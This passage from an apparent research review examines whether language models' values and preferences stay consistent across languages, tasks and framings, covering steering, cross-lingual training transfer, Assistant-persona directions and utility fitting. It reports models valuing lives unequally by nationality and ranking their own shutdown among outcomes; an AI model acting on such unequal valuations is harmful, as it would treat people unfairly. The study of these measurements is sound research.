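The same dilemma could draw different answers in different languages. The table gives the average agreement with the value-upholding actions, out of 100, in the four languages with published averages:

| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
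|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89.0 | 93.7 | 90.2 | 89.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.0 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 87.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.5 | 88.5 | 87.0 | 81.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.6 | 88.1 | 79.6 | 91.4 |

If Chinese prompts brought out values from Chinese texts, support for these values should be highest in Chinese. That wasn't true of any of the four models, and Mistral's support was by far the lowest in Chinese. Mistral learned mainly from English, so its Chinese scores may reflect poor comprehension. Language mattered less when the models had to choose between options in a dilemma. Qwen3-8B's average support for the value-upholding option was between 61.7% and 62.7% in all four languages, although opposite changes on individual dilemmas could cancel out in the average.

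Next, the researchers computed a direction for each value from the difference in a model's activity between the two kinds of option. They added it to the layers that best separated the two:

new activity = old activity + αv,

where α sets the strength of the push. Directions taken from the Chinese dilemmas raised agreement in all five other languages, which Xu, Xu and colleagues take as evidence that languages partly share their representations of these values.

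It is less clear which values the languages share. The rejected option always favours short-term or personal gain, so the direction for patriotism, for example, may largely represent unselfishness. Comparing patriotic options with unselfish ones that conflict with patriotism would help separate the two.

The result also shows how a model can use the same direction across languages and still give different answers. Suppose one direction represents approval of cohabitation in every language, and the model's activations normally lie further along it in English than in Arabic. Steering along that direction might raise the English score from 75 to 85 and the Arabic score from 45 to 55, leaving the 30-point gap unchanged. To explain the gap, researchers would need to know why the activations differ before steering.

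### Training a value in one language

Steering lasts only as long as researchers keep adding the direction. Training changes the network itself, so researchers can use it to test whether languages have separate values. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) explain how. A model that gives the same political answers in English and German may have one set of opinions, or two sets that happen to agree. Researchers can then change its opinions using only English text. The German answers should also change if the model has one set, and stay the same if it has two.

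Researchers gave 15 models 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party, in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Six models answered consistently enough when the statements were reworded to compare across languages, and there were few differences between languages in their answers. One exception was that answers in German, Spanish and Italian favoured environmental protection more than those in English.

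The researchers then trained two models towards left-wing or right-wing views using English party manifestos. The method, direct preference optimization, gives a model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable. The models' opinions shifted almost uniformly in all five languages. This is strong evidence that the models don't have fully separate political opinions for each language, since training on English text alone changed their German answers.

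All five are European languages with plenty of training text, so transfer to Tamil or Swahili might be weaker. The experiment also tested how new opinions spread between languages. A model's older opinions could still have come from different texts in each language, and a later push in one direction could shift them all without making them equal.

In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found that English training can also weaken a value in other languages. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had been further trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. They then trained copies of this model on English data, either general helpful answers or computer code. To test the copies for compassion, they used 30 questions in English and 84 in other languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Thai.

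The copy trained on helpful answers became much less compassionate in both groups of questions. In English, it scored 32 points below the copy trained on code, and in the other languages it scored 26 points below. On a broader test of moral reasoning, the code-trained copy led by 25.5 points in English, but the lead disappeared when the researchers included Malay and Hindi. Seawell and colleagues suggest that the model had encoded compassion more deeply than general reasoning skills.

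Another of their findings complicates this contrast. When the moral reasoning questions were in Hindi, the code-trained copy replied in Hindi 60% of the time and the other copy 23%. Replies in Hindi scored 22 to 27 points lower than replies in English for both copies, so the code-trained copy lost points largely because it used the user's language more often. The compassion results could have a related problem. If the models often answered those questions in English too, part of the apparent transfer would only show that a model can read a question in Hindi and answer it as it would in English. Scoring the replies in each language separately would show whether this happened.

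Standards for a good answer also seem to transfer between languages. A reward model scores answers so that developers can train another model to produce higher-scoring ones. In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) found that a reward model trained on English preferences ranked answers usefully in most of the other languages they tried. They used these rankings to train two models on the models' own answers. On open-ended writing in 15 languages, the trained models beat the originals in 28 of 30 comparisons. However, a preference for clear and relevant answers is easier to share than a view on cohabitation, so this is stronger evidence about common standards of quality than about contested values.

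### The Assistant in 31 languages

If the values a user meets belong to the Assistant persona, as the persona selection model suggests, it matters whether the Assistant is the same in every language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, measured this in Qwen3-32B. They put 50 questions to the model in 31 languages, such as what makes life meaningful. The model answered once as itself and then in 30 roles, including a doctor, a soldier and an alien. For each language, they calculated

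assistant direction = average activity as itself − average activity in the roles.

The cosine similarity between the English direction and those of the other 30 languages ranged from 0.378 for Swahili (an angle of about 68 degrees) to 0.911 for Spanish (about 24 degrees), with a mean of 0.743. When the researchers repeated the whole procedure in English, the two English directions had a similarity of 0.969 (about 14 degrees).

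Some of the Swahili gap could be noise, because a direction estimated from a limited number of answers is never exact. Two Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886. Noise makes two directions look less alike than they are, and a standard correction divides the measured similarity by the square root of the product of the two repeat scores:

0.378 / √(0.886 × 0.969) ≈ 0.378 / 0.927 ≈ 0.41.

So noise explains very little of the difference, assuming errors in the two languages are independent. The correction can't remove errors that recur in every run. GPT-5.6 Sol translated the roles and questions, and nobody checked the translations by hand. If it mistranslated a role into Swahili, a second run with the same translation would repeat the mistake.

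The similarity to English rose with a language's share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages (ρ = 0.774). Similarity averaged 0.846 for languages with more than 1% of the pages and 0.577 for those with less than 0.1%. Languages with more data also tended to have a larger gap between the Assistant and the roles. The link with data volume held after controlling for how much a language's vocabulary differs from English and how many tokens the model needs to write it, and it also appeared in Gemma 2 27B and, more weakly, in Llama 3.3 70B. Since the study didn't vary the training data, it can't establish that scarce data causes the difference.

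Chinese is an exception. It has plenty of text online, and Qwen's developer is Chinese, yet its similarity to English was only 0.621. Its average similarity to the other 29 languages was 0.509, while those languages averaged 0.785 with one another. Chinese also had the largest gap between the Assistant and the roles of all 31 languages. Yoo and colleagues suggest that training on politically sensitive topics may have given the Chinese Assistant a rule-following habit that the English one lacks. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

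The size of the differences depends partly on the method. Calculating the direction by contrasting the Assistant with only five very different roles raised the average similarity to English to 0.918 for the languages with the most data and 0.713 for those with the least. The directions also share recognizable content. Yoo and colleagues found that in 26 languages, the word that the direction most inclines the model to say was "recommendations" or "policies".

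A difference in direction may not come from the Assistant. The direction is a contrast between two averages, so it changes if the model plays a soldier or a shaman differently in Swahili, even if the Assistant stays the same. Qwen stayed fully in character in only 38% of its answers in languages with little data, compared with 82% in languages with the most data. The researchers recalculated the directions without filtering out the poor performances, and the link with data volume was unchanged. This doesn't rule out an effect of role-play quality, because the role-play being compared was still worse in languages with little data.

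They also compared the model's activity as itself, without subtracting the roles, and its similarity to English again rose with the amount of data. But this activity represents the language being used as well as the Assistant's character, so it would differ between languages even if the character didn't.

### Why one concept can get two scores

A model can have one concept and one standard of judgment and still give two scores. Suppose its activity is the sum of a concept part and a language part, as in the equation that Dumas and colleagues used, and that later layers calculate the score with fixed weights w:

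score = w · (z_C + z_i) = w · z_C + w · z_i.

Suppose cohabitation contributes 60 points to a score, English adds 15, and Arabic subtracts 15. The score is then 75 in English and 45 in Arabic, even though the concept and the weights are the same in both languages.

This simple version can't be the whole explanation. If it were, Arabic prompts would lower every score by the same 30 points, but in the informal test of March 2026 they lowered some scores and raised others. The language must therefore affect some concepts more than others, either by changing their associations or by changing how the model judges them. Moral verdicts may fit the simple version better, since changing the reasoning language mostly made models more or less severe and left their priorities in a similar order. But *One Model, Many Morals* found that the prominence of particular values varied by language and between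 reasoning steps.

Different directions don't prove different goals either. A direction affects behaviour only through what later layers do with it. Suppose the model represents "be helpful" as (1, 0) in English and (0.4, 0.9) in Swahili. The cosine similarity is about 0.41, close to the corrected figure for the assistant direction. If later layers produce the same helpful answer from both vectors, the model has the same goal in both languages but represents it differently. Evidence of different goals would have to come from the model's behaviour in the two languages.

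The training experiments are more informative about goals because they measure answers. They count against the strict form of the several-value-sets reading, in which each language has its own values that training in another language can't change. A looser form, in which the languages share most of their mechanisms but start from different positions, fits all of these results. The one-disposition reading also fits them, if its defenders can explain why a single disposition would produce harsher judgments of cohabitation in Arabic.

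Patching could help locate the cause. Researchers could replace the activity for "living together before marriage" in an Arabic prompt with the average over many languages, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. If the score rose most of the way from 45 to 75, the Arabic phrase must have carried associations that the average removed. If it stayed near 45, the difference would lie in how the model makes judgments in Arabic. The patch would have to cover the whole phrase and all later layers, since the word for "marriage" alone might bring the associations back.

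## Do a model's preferences fit together like those of a single agent?

Training a model on English text can change its opinions in German, so its languages are not isolated from one another. But its opinions could still conflict. Even in English, it might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no single ranking can represent such a cycle. If these cycles were common, there would be little point in asking whether the model's Arabic answers express the same goals as its English ones.

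### Fitting a utility function to choices

The best-known evidence for coherence comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They compiled 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They then showed 23 models two events at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. They usually gave a model each prompt ten times and used both orders of the options. Because 500 events make 124,750 pairs, they asked about only some of them. An algorithm chose mostly pairs that earlier answers suggested were close in value, since those are the most informative.

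A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, and an ordinary utility function can't represent that. Mazeika and colleagues therefore used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. In this model, the utility of an outcome varies from one choice to the next around a mean μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)],

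where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose x has a mean of 1.0, y has a mean of 0.2, and both have a variance of 0.5. Then

P(x over y) = Φ[(1.0 − 0.2) / √(0.5 + 0.5)] = Φ(0.8) ≈ 0.79,

so the model should choose x about 79% of the time. With the same means and variances of 8, the figure would be only 58%, because the noise would swamp the difference.

Researchers find the means and variances that best match a model's choices, then check whether these numbers predict choices not used in the fitting. If they do, a single ranking with some noise describes the model well.

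### The case for coherence

Comparing three outcomes in pairs takes three choices, which can come out in eight ways. Two of the eight are cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, so a model that answered at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time. The largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested did so less than 1% of the time. Larger models were also more decisive, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately.

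The preferences were consistent in other ways too. If an agent values outcomes consistently, a 50% chance of each of two outcomes should have a utility halfway between theirs. Larger models came closer to this, including when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was roughly the average of the utilities of individual candidates winning, weighted by the model's estimates of their chances. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

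Mazeika and colleagues also looked for utilities inside the models. They trained probes, which are simple formulas that extract information from a network's activity, to predict an outcome's utility from the model's activity when that outcome was presented alone. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. So these models seem to represent something like an outcome's value even when there is nothing to compare it with. But a probe can't show that a model uses this information to choose. The results could be the same if the models only represented how good most people consider each outcome.

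Later studies found similar coherence in newer models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the fitting with seven models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. Three of the four sets of outcomes involved numbers of lives saved, which make many comparisons easy, but the average was 92.1% even for the fourth set, political policies, where the answers are much less obvious. However, offering the models outcomes they preferred did not improve their work. In choices between investment portfolios, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports transitivity scores from 0.957 to 1.000, where 1 means no cycles.

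### The same choices in seven languages

Mazeika and colleagues also asked for preferences in Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish, and compared the utilities with those in English. GPT-4o's utilities correlated strongly across the seven languages, as did GPT-4o mini's. These correlations would be hard to explain if each language had an unrelated set of values, and they are some of the most direct evidence that a model's preferences stay the same when the language changes.

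However, a strong correlation can hide reversals on contested questions. Consider an invented model with these mean utilities:

| Outcome | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Global poverty falls by 10% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Scientists discover a new species | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A couple live together, then marry | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| A couple marry, then live together | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| A budget dispute shuts down the US government | −1.5 | −1.5 |
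| An asteroid devastates the Earth | −3.0 | −3.0 |

Both columns have an average of 0 and the same spread, so the correlation is the sum of the products divided by the sum of the squares:

r = (9 + 2.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 2.25 + 9) / (9 + 2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 2.25 + 9) = 22 / 23 ≈ 0.96.

The model ranks 14 of the 15 possible pairs in the same order in English and Arabic, but its preference about cohabitation reverses. If each outcome has a variance of 0.5, the model prefers living together first 84% of the time in English and 16% of the time in Arabic.

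The real list contains many easy comparisons of this kind. For example, 17 of its outcomes differ only in how much money the model receives, from $1 to $100 million (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026, *Incoherent Values?*). Any model that can compare numbers should rank those the same way in Arabic and English. Suppose 50 of 500 outcomes were contested, with utilities of 0.5 or −0.5, and all 50 changed sign in Arabic. If the other 450 kept the same utilities, with an average squared utility of 1, the correlation between the English and Arabic utilities would still be about 0.95.

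So GPT-4o's strong correlation is compatible with shifts like those in the informal March 2026 test, where Arabic prompts lowered the scores for premarital sex and homosexuality. A better check would measure the correlation for contested outcomes alone and the share of pairs on which the model reverses its choice.

The correlation between a model's utilities in different languages should also be compared with the correlation between different models' utilities. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of different models become more alike as the models get larger, probably because they learn from overlapping data. Two companies' models can both prefer less poverty to an asteroid strike without being one agent. If GPT-4o has one set of preferences, its Arabic utilities should match its English ones more closely than the English utilities of another company's model do.

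The method can detect a large change in values. When Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as particular American politicians, its utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. GPT-4o's values in Arabic and English evidently don't differ as much as those of the simulated Trump and Sanders. Some of that contrast probably comes from the choice of outcomes, though, because the political comparisons used policy proposals rather than outcomes involving kayaks and asteroids.

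### What if the model can decline to choose?

The study's most widely discussed result was that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Nobody asked the model for that rate. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of saving N lives in each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where a is how much the model cares about numbers and b is the utility of saving one life there. If a is the same for two countries, the exchange rate between them is

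e^((b₁ − b₂) / a).

The exchange rate is about 10 when a = 1 and the difference in b is 2.3, and also when a = 0.2 and the difference is 0.46. But if each outcome has a variance of 0.5, the model would favour one country's citizen over the other's 99% of the time in the first case and 68% of the time in the second. An alarming exchange rate can therefore come from a mild preference in a model whose utilities depend only weakly on the number of people.

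Khan and colleagues suspected that the lack of a neutral answer had produced the unequal values. They had GPT-4o compare lives in all 55 pairs of the same 11 countries, using a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle. It chose "no preference" every time. When they removed the middle option, a hierarchy of countries reappeared. They conclude that such answers largely result from how researchers ask the question.

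One reply is that a forced choice is meant to expose weak preferences that a neutral option would hide. A person who says that two candidates are equally good may still tend to hire one over the other. Another reply is that GPT-4o may have learned to say that all lives are equal, in which case its neutral answers reflect that training. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny any such preference when asked outright. The two formats may predict behavior in different situations, the neutral option when a model can treat people equally and the forced choice when it must pick one.

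In *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, Arctotherium used a similar forced-choice method on other models and found only one that valued lives roughly equally across race and sex. That makes the pattern look common, but repeating the forced choices can't settle the dispute, because the models might have chosen a neutral answer if they had been offered one.

A model can have no preference between options and still be coherent. A utility function that gives every country the same number exactly represents GPT-4o's 55 neutral answers. Khan and colleagues' result is therefore a strong objection to the claim that GPT-4o values nationalities unequally, but a much weaker objection to the claim that its preferences are coherent.

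Mazeika and colleagues argue that models express indifference by choosing the same position regardless of which option is there. GPT-4o chose "A" when offered $3,000 or a car, whichever was option A. It took the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. That is what we would expect if it valued the car at around $3,000 and said "A" when it had no preference. Across many models, averaging the two orders made the utilities better at predicting other choices.

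Utilities fitted to pairs may also fail to predict choices among three or more options, which real decisions usually involve. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports that models violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding a third option should not change the relative odds of choosing the original two. For example, if someone picks tea twice as often as coffee, offering juice as well should leave that ratio unchanged. People violate the principle too, so violating it isn't a sign that models have no preferences.

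### Seven versions of the same outcome

Ajayi and colleagues tested whether preferences extend sensibly to new outcomes. They took 100 outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each by changing one feature. A backup generator might range from barely usable to excellent. They then paired each version with the same 30 unrelated outcomes and ran 20 trials per pair, half in each order. A model that prefers a mediocre generator to a kayak should choose an excellent generator over the kayak at least as often as it chooses the mediocre one.

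The seven versions give seven win rates against each rival, and the model passes if

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃ ≤ p₄ ≤ p₅ ≤ p₆ ≤ p₇.

Win rates of 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90% pass. If the fifth rate were 48% instead of 65%, the whole series would fail. Each model produced 3,000 such series. The GPT-5.4 family passed this often:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
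| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning mattered more than size, since the smallest model with reasoning beat the largest without it. The middle-sized model did best in both columns. These results conflict with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that coherence grows with scale. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, or training a small model on a larger one's outputs, may make the small model more consistent than the larger one, but they didn't test this.

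Reasoning clearly helped the GPT-5.4 models, but it doesn't reliably make a model's preferences more coherent. The gains were much smaller for Claude Opus 4.6, whose score rose from 76.0% to 80.1% with reasoning, and for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, whose score rose from 71.9% to 74.0%. Reasoning lowered the score of GLM-4.5, a Chinese model, from 79.5% to 70.7%.

The test is very strict, because one small dip in six steps is enough to fail. If each step had an independent 5% chance of a dip, a model would pass 0.95⁶ ≈ 74% of the time, which is GPT-5.4 mini's score with reasoning. By the same calculation, the full-size GPT-5.4's 59% pass rate with reasoning corresponds to dips at about 8.5% of steps, and its pass rate without reasoning corresponds to 14%. Many dips may also be harmless. If a model chose one generator over the kayak in 65% of trials and a slightly better generator over the kayak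 in 60%, it would fail even though it preferred both generators to the kayak.

Less strict measures from the same experiment are more favourable to the models. On average, 77% of the series had a statistically significant upward trend. Ajayi and colleagues also fitted an equation that predicted choices from the strength of an outcome and the outcome it was paired with. They tested the equation on choices not used to fit it, and it scored 92% on a measure where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. It scored 66% after they shuffled the seven strengths. So the models respond to better versions of an outcome in a fairly regular way, with frequent local exceptions.

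Random sampling probably doesn't explain those exceptions. Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and report that most win rates were close to 0 or 100%. The models also didn't misunderstand which version was better. When GPT-5.4 compared two versions of the same outcome directly, it chose the better one about 99% of the time. If it also preferred the worse version to a kayak and the kayak to the better version, its preferences would form a cycle. The pass rate doesn't separate such cycles from harmless dips, so it doesn't show how common the cycles are.

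Changes in wording are a more likely cause, since each version of an outcome has its own text. The texts may also differ in more than one feature. GPT-5.5 audited 146 sets and judged all six steps clean in only nine, and Ajayi and colleagues kept most of the 115 inconclusive sets. Still, a model that prefers the stronger version of an outcome in a direct comparison should choose it at least as often as the weaker one against the same alternative, whatever else changed in the text.

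The test can also be too easy, because a series that stays at 0% or 100% throughout passes. Passing such a series is sometimes right, since even an excellent generator should lose to a fall in global poverty. But a model can also score highly when the changed feature doesn't affect its choices. Opus 4.6 with reasoning passed 80.1% of the time, although only 58.0% of its series had a significant upward trend, so at least 22% of its series passed without one.

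Scores also differed by topic. With reasoning, models averaged 89% on outcomes about life and species, 43% on religion and 39% on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text. The evidence is limited, since there were only three sets of outcomes about personal freedom and one about religion. But if they are right, preferences are least coherent on the kinds of topics where answers also change with the language, and this incoherence would barely affect a correlation over 500 assorted outcomes.

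### One ranking or several?

Averaging can make preferences look more orderly than they are. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was worse. The wrongs were of seven kinds, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, which make 21 pairs. The researchers presented each pair at six levels of severity and in both orders, so each model produced 12 sets of 21 choices, 60 sets in all. None of the models could reason before answering.

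In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking could represent the choices. This is far more than chance would produce. There are 2²¹ ≈ 2.1 million ways to make 21 choices, and only 7! = 5,040 of them fit a ranking, so random choices would fit one in about 1 of every 416 sets. But the model followed its ranking with a probability of at least 90% on every pair in only eight sets. GPT-5.2 did best, with a ranking in 10 of its 12 sets, six of which met the 90% threshold.

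The rankings were much less stable than those figures suggest. Reversing the order of the two wrongs changed the ranking, or the places where no ranking fitted, in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm worst of the seven wrongs, but second from last after the reversal. A habit of choosing the option in a certain position can produce a perfect ranking by itself. If physical harm always came before unfairness, and unfairness before disloyalty, a model that always chose the first option would appear to rank them in that order.

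When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a clean ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking did not match the ranking in any individual set. Some differences between severity levels may be reasonable, since a minor injury need not be worse than a major betrayal. A ranking that depends on which option came first is harder to defend.

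This is a problem for the view that order effects express indifference. Averaging over both orders gives 50% both when the model is indifferent and when it has a firm preference that reverses with the order. Pooling answers from two languages would hide a reversal between them in the same way.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, take the opposite approach and try to separate the rankings that an average combines. Even perfectly coherent rankings can produce a cycle when mixed. Suppose a model uses each of these rankings a third of the time, where L is living together first, M is marrying first and S is separating:

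- L over M over S
- M over S over L
- S over L over M

It will choose L over M, M over S, and S over L, each two thirds of the time.

Chawla and colleagues had seven open models choose between pairs of jokes, cities, radioactive isotopes, and people in moral dilemmas. In the dilemmas, a runaway car had to hit one of two people. GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. No single ranking fits all three choices, so the researchers estimated how many rankings it took to explain each model's choices. On the dilemmas, it took nearly four for GPT-OSS and about two for Gemma 3 12B. It took only one for the newer and larger Gemma 4 31B, and that ranking protected children and pregnant women. Several rankings often predicted new choices better than one did.

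This resembles the reading that a model has several sets of values, but within a single language. However, not every ranking represents a set of values, because some models also needed several rankings for questions of fact. OLMo 3 7B needed nearly five to compare the populations of American cities. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in some of its rankings and 41st in another, which reflects confusion about Denver rather than conflicting values.

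These results also don't rule out the kind of utility function that Mazeika and colleagues fitted. Chawla and colleagues' main statistical test assumes that every item is equally noisy, whereas the Thurstonian model gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose x nearly always beats y, and y narrowly beats z, whose utility is extremely uncertain. Then x may also beat z only narrowly. The test would count that pattern as a violation, even though the average utilities rank x above y and y above z. A real cycle, such as the one among the athlete, the executive and the old woman, is harder to explain this way.

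Even allowing for these objections, models' preferences show a good deal of coherence. In English, with a fixed form of question, a single noisy ranking predicts most choices between policies in several recent models, and GPT-5.2 ranks moral wrongs far more consistently than chance would predict. These results don't fit the strongest version of the no-stable-values reading, which holds that the form of the question determines every answer. But the rankings are unreliable where two options are close in value, and they may not hold when the task changes. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models' preferences between countries shift with the deployment context.

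Researchers have largely not tested whether a model's ranking of outcomes on contested subjects holds across languages. They could fit utilities separately in English and Arabic, using only outcomes on which people disagree, and analyze the two orders of presentation separately. If each language gave a clean ranking but the two rankings disagreed about cohabitation, the model's preferences would be coherent within each language but not across the two. If neither language gave a clean ranking, we could infer little from the 75 and the 45 about what the model prefers in either.

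## Do those preferences hold when the task or framing changes?

Mazeika and colleagues found coherent preferences by asking models which of two outcomes they preferred, without any surrounding task. People usually ask models for things like a news article or a school essay instead, and the model makes value judgments while writing it. If those judgments change with the task even in English, the gap between the 75 and the 45 may be due less to Arabic than to context in general.

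### The same choices in five tasks

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* varies the deployment context, meaning the task that contains the value choice. Five models made over 1.2 million choices between pairs of options, all in English. In one context, the prompt contained only the question. In the other four, the model had to weigh the options as part of writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a vlog script. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing.

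In the first experiment, models compared pairs of countries drawn from a set of 15. They said which country had better vibes, cooler people, more beautiful people, a more interesting culture or a higher life expectancy, and which was more democratic. The models answered in five contexts, and the researchers compared the contexts two at a time, which gave 60 tests per model (ten pairs of contexts for each of six questions). They counted only choices that stayed the same when the two countries swapped places. In 37% of the tests, the models' choices differed significantly between the two contexts.

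The researchers also tested whether Llama 3.3 70B's choices changed with details that shouldn't matter. Changing the task made a statistically significant difference in 22 of 60 tests (37%), rewording the instructions in 3 of 30 (10%), and changing the temperature in 8 of 150 (5%). At a significance threshold of 0.05, about 5% of tests would be significant by chance, so temperature had no detectable effect. The rewording was mild ("writing" a Reddit post became "composing" one), and a larger change might have affected more choices.

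Some of the effect concerns facts rather than values. The contexts differed in 40% of the tests on matters of taste and in 31% of those on democracy and life expectancy, where a model should mostly be reporting facts. The shifts were larger on matters of taste, though. The gap in average rank between the mostly richer countries of the Global North and the mostly poorer ones of the Global South varied across contexts by 1.9 places on matters of taste and by 0.4 on the factual questions.

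Compared with its own average, every model also favoured the South more in a vlog script and the North more when answering the bare question. If the shifts were random, all five models would shift the same way in a given context only about one time in 16. That could happen by luck in one of the five contexts. But random errors would not explain why Llama 3.3 70B favoured the South more in the vlog script than when answering the bare question at every temperature, with the reworded instructions, and without written reasoning. Perhaps the models all learned from text in which vlogs praise Brazil or Kenya more than essays do.

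### Fifty outcomes

The second experiment followed the method of *Utility Engineering* with 50 outcomes, including sums of money, deaths averted in seven regions, rescued animals, the model's own shutdown and a nuclear war. Each model compared every pair of outcomes in every context, and the researchers fitted a separate set of utilities for each context. The rankings from any two contexts had a correlation of 0.96 on average, but 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts.

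As with the correlations between languages, a high figure can hide small reversals. Outcomes moved an average of 2.5 places out of 50. Each outcome was also compared across ten pairs of contexts, and for any single pair only 21.9% of the differences were significant.

Rank changes were most common for animals (34% of tests) and human lives (24%), and least common for world events (7%), where nuclear war stayed near the bottom for every model. Some changes among the human lives are expected, because an impartial model would value preventing a death in Europe and one in South Asia equally, so a tiny shift could reorder the regions. A tiny shift is a less likely explanation for one change in Claude Sonnet 4.6. In school essays, it ranked preventing an AI from replicating and modifying itself above preventing a death in six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in vlog scripts and for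 none in the other contexts.

Claude was the most sensitive to context of the five models in both experiments, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least. In the country experiment, contexts differed significantly in 33 of 60 tests for Claude and 15 of 60 for Llama. Capable models might be better at identifying what a task calls for. But a test also detects a shift more easily when a model's answers are otherwise steady. The average outcome moved 2.6 places between two contexts for Claude and 2.7 for Llama, so Claude's rank changes were more consistent but not larger.

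The bare question was a poor baseline because only the Reddit post produced rankings that differed more from the rest. *Utility Engineering* therefore measured preferences in one fairly unusual context.

### Exchange rates

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* calculates the exchange rate between two outcomes as a ratio of their utilities,

rate = |μ_A / μ_B|,

with the utility of "no change" set to 0. Suppose a model answering the bare question gives saving a life a utility of 3.0 and receiving $1 million a utility of 1.0. The exchange rate is 3. If the utilities in a Reddit post are 2.4 and 2.0, the rate is 1.2. The model still ranks the life above the money, but the first rate is 2.5 times the second.

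The study found something close to this. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest, averaged over the models. The ratio ranged from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude, so by this measure Claude's shifts were larger as well as more regular.

The 2.47 figure is less certain than the results for countries. The researchers checked the effects of rewording and temperature only on the country rankings, so nobody knows how much the exchange rates would vary if the task stayed the same. Written reasoning also affects the result, since Qwen3 30B's figure fell from 2.33 to 1.36 when it had to answer immediately.

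The rates also depend on how much the model values "no change", which Mistral Small 4 ranked much lower in Reddit posts. Suppose its appeal drops by 1 and nothing else changes. Because the study fixes "no change" at 0, the utility of the life rises from 3.0 to 4.0 and that of the money from 1.0 to 2.0. The exchange rate falls from 3 to 2, even though the model prefers the life to the money as strongly as before.

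A ratio of utilities also differs from Mazeika and colleagues' exchange rate, which compares numbers of lives, roughly ten American to one Japanese. That rate is sensitive to framing too. In an informal rerun of their experiment, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as 6.2 American ones. The original question didn't say that the people in the other option would die. When the prompt made this explicit, the rate fell to 1.7, though Japan still ranked above the United States.

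### Does the model prefer something else, or write something else?

A model might choose differently in a Reddit post because its preference has changed, or because it infers that the user wants a livelier post. Claude, for example, ranked owing money higher in Reddit posts than elsewhere. Writing for Reddit seems unlikely to make Claude want debt, but a huge debt may make a better story. In the vlog task, the model writes lines for the user to speak, so the preference it states is arguably the user's.

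Both explanations predict the same choice of A or B, and the experiment changed only the prompt, so the researchers could not distinguish the two explanations. They argue that the choices depend on context whatever the cause. A later study could separate the explanations by having the model write the post and then make a decision that affects something outside the post, such as which of two charities receives a donation. If writing the post changed the preference itself, the choice of charity should change too.

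The researchers conclude that reported preferences and utilities depend on the context in which they are measured and are not fixed properties of a model. That conclusion is fair for exchange rates and close rankings, but much less convincing for the broad ranking, which hardly changed. A defender of the one-disposition reading could say that the model has one rough order of priorities and adjusts the details to suit the genre. The regular direction of the shifts fits that account well.

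Easy comparisons inflate the 0.96 figure, as they probably did for GPT-4o's utilities in seven languages, so it is weaker evidence for one disposition than it looks. The animal rankings are a better test because whether 100 elephants matter more than 100 dolphins has no obvious answer. These rankings correlated at 0.92 on average between contexts, which suggests that much of the order carries over even on questions without an easy answer, though no single list of utilities applies unchanged to every task.

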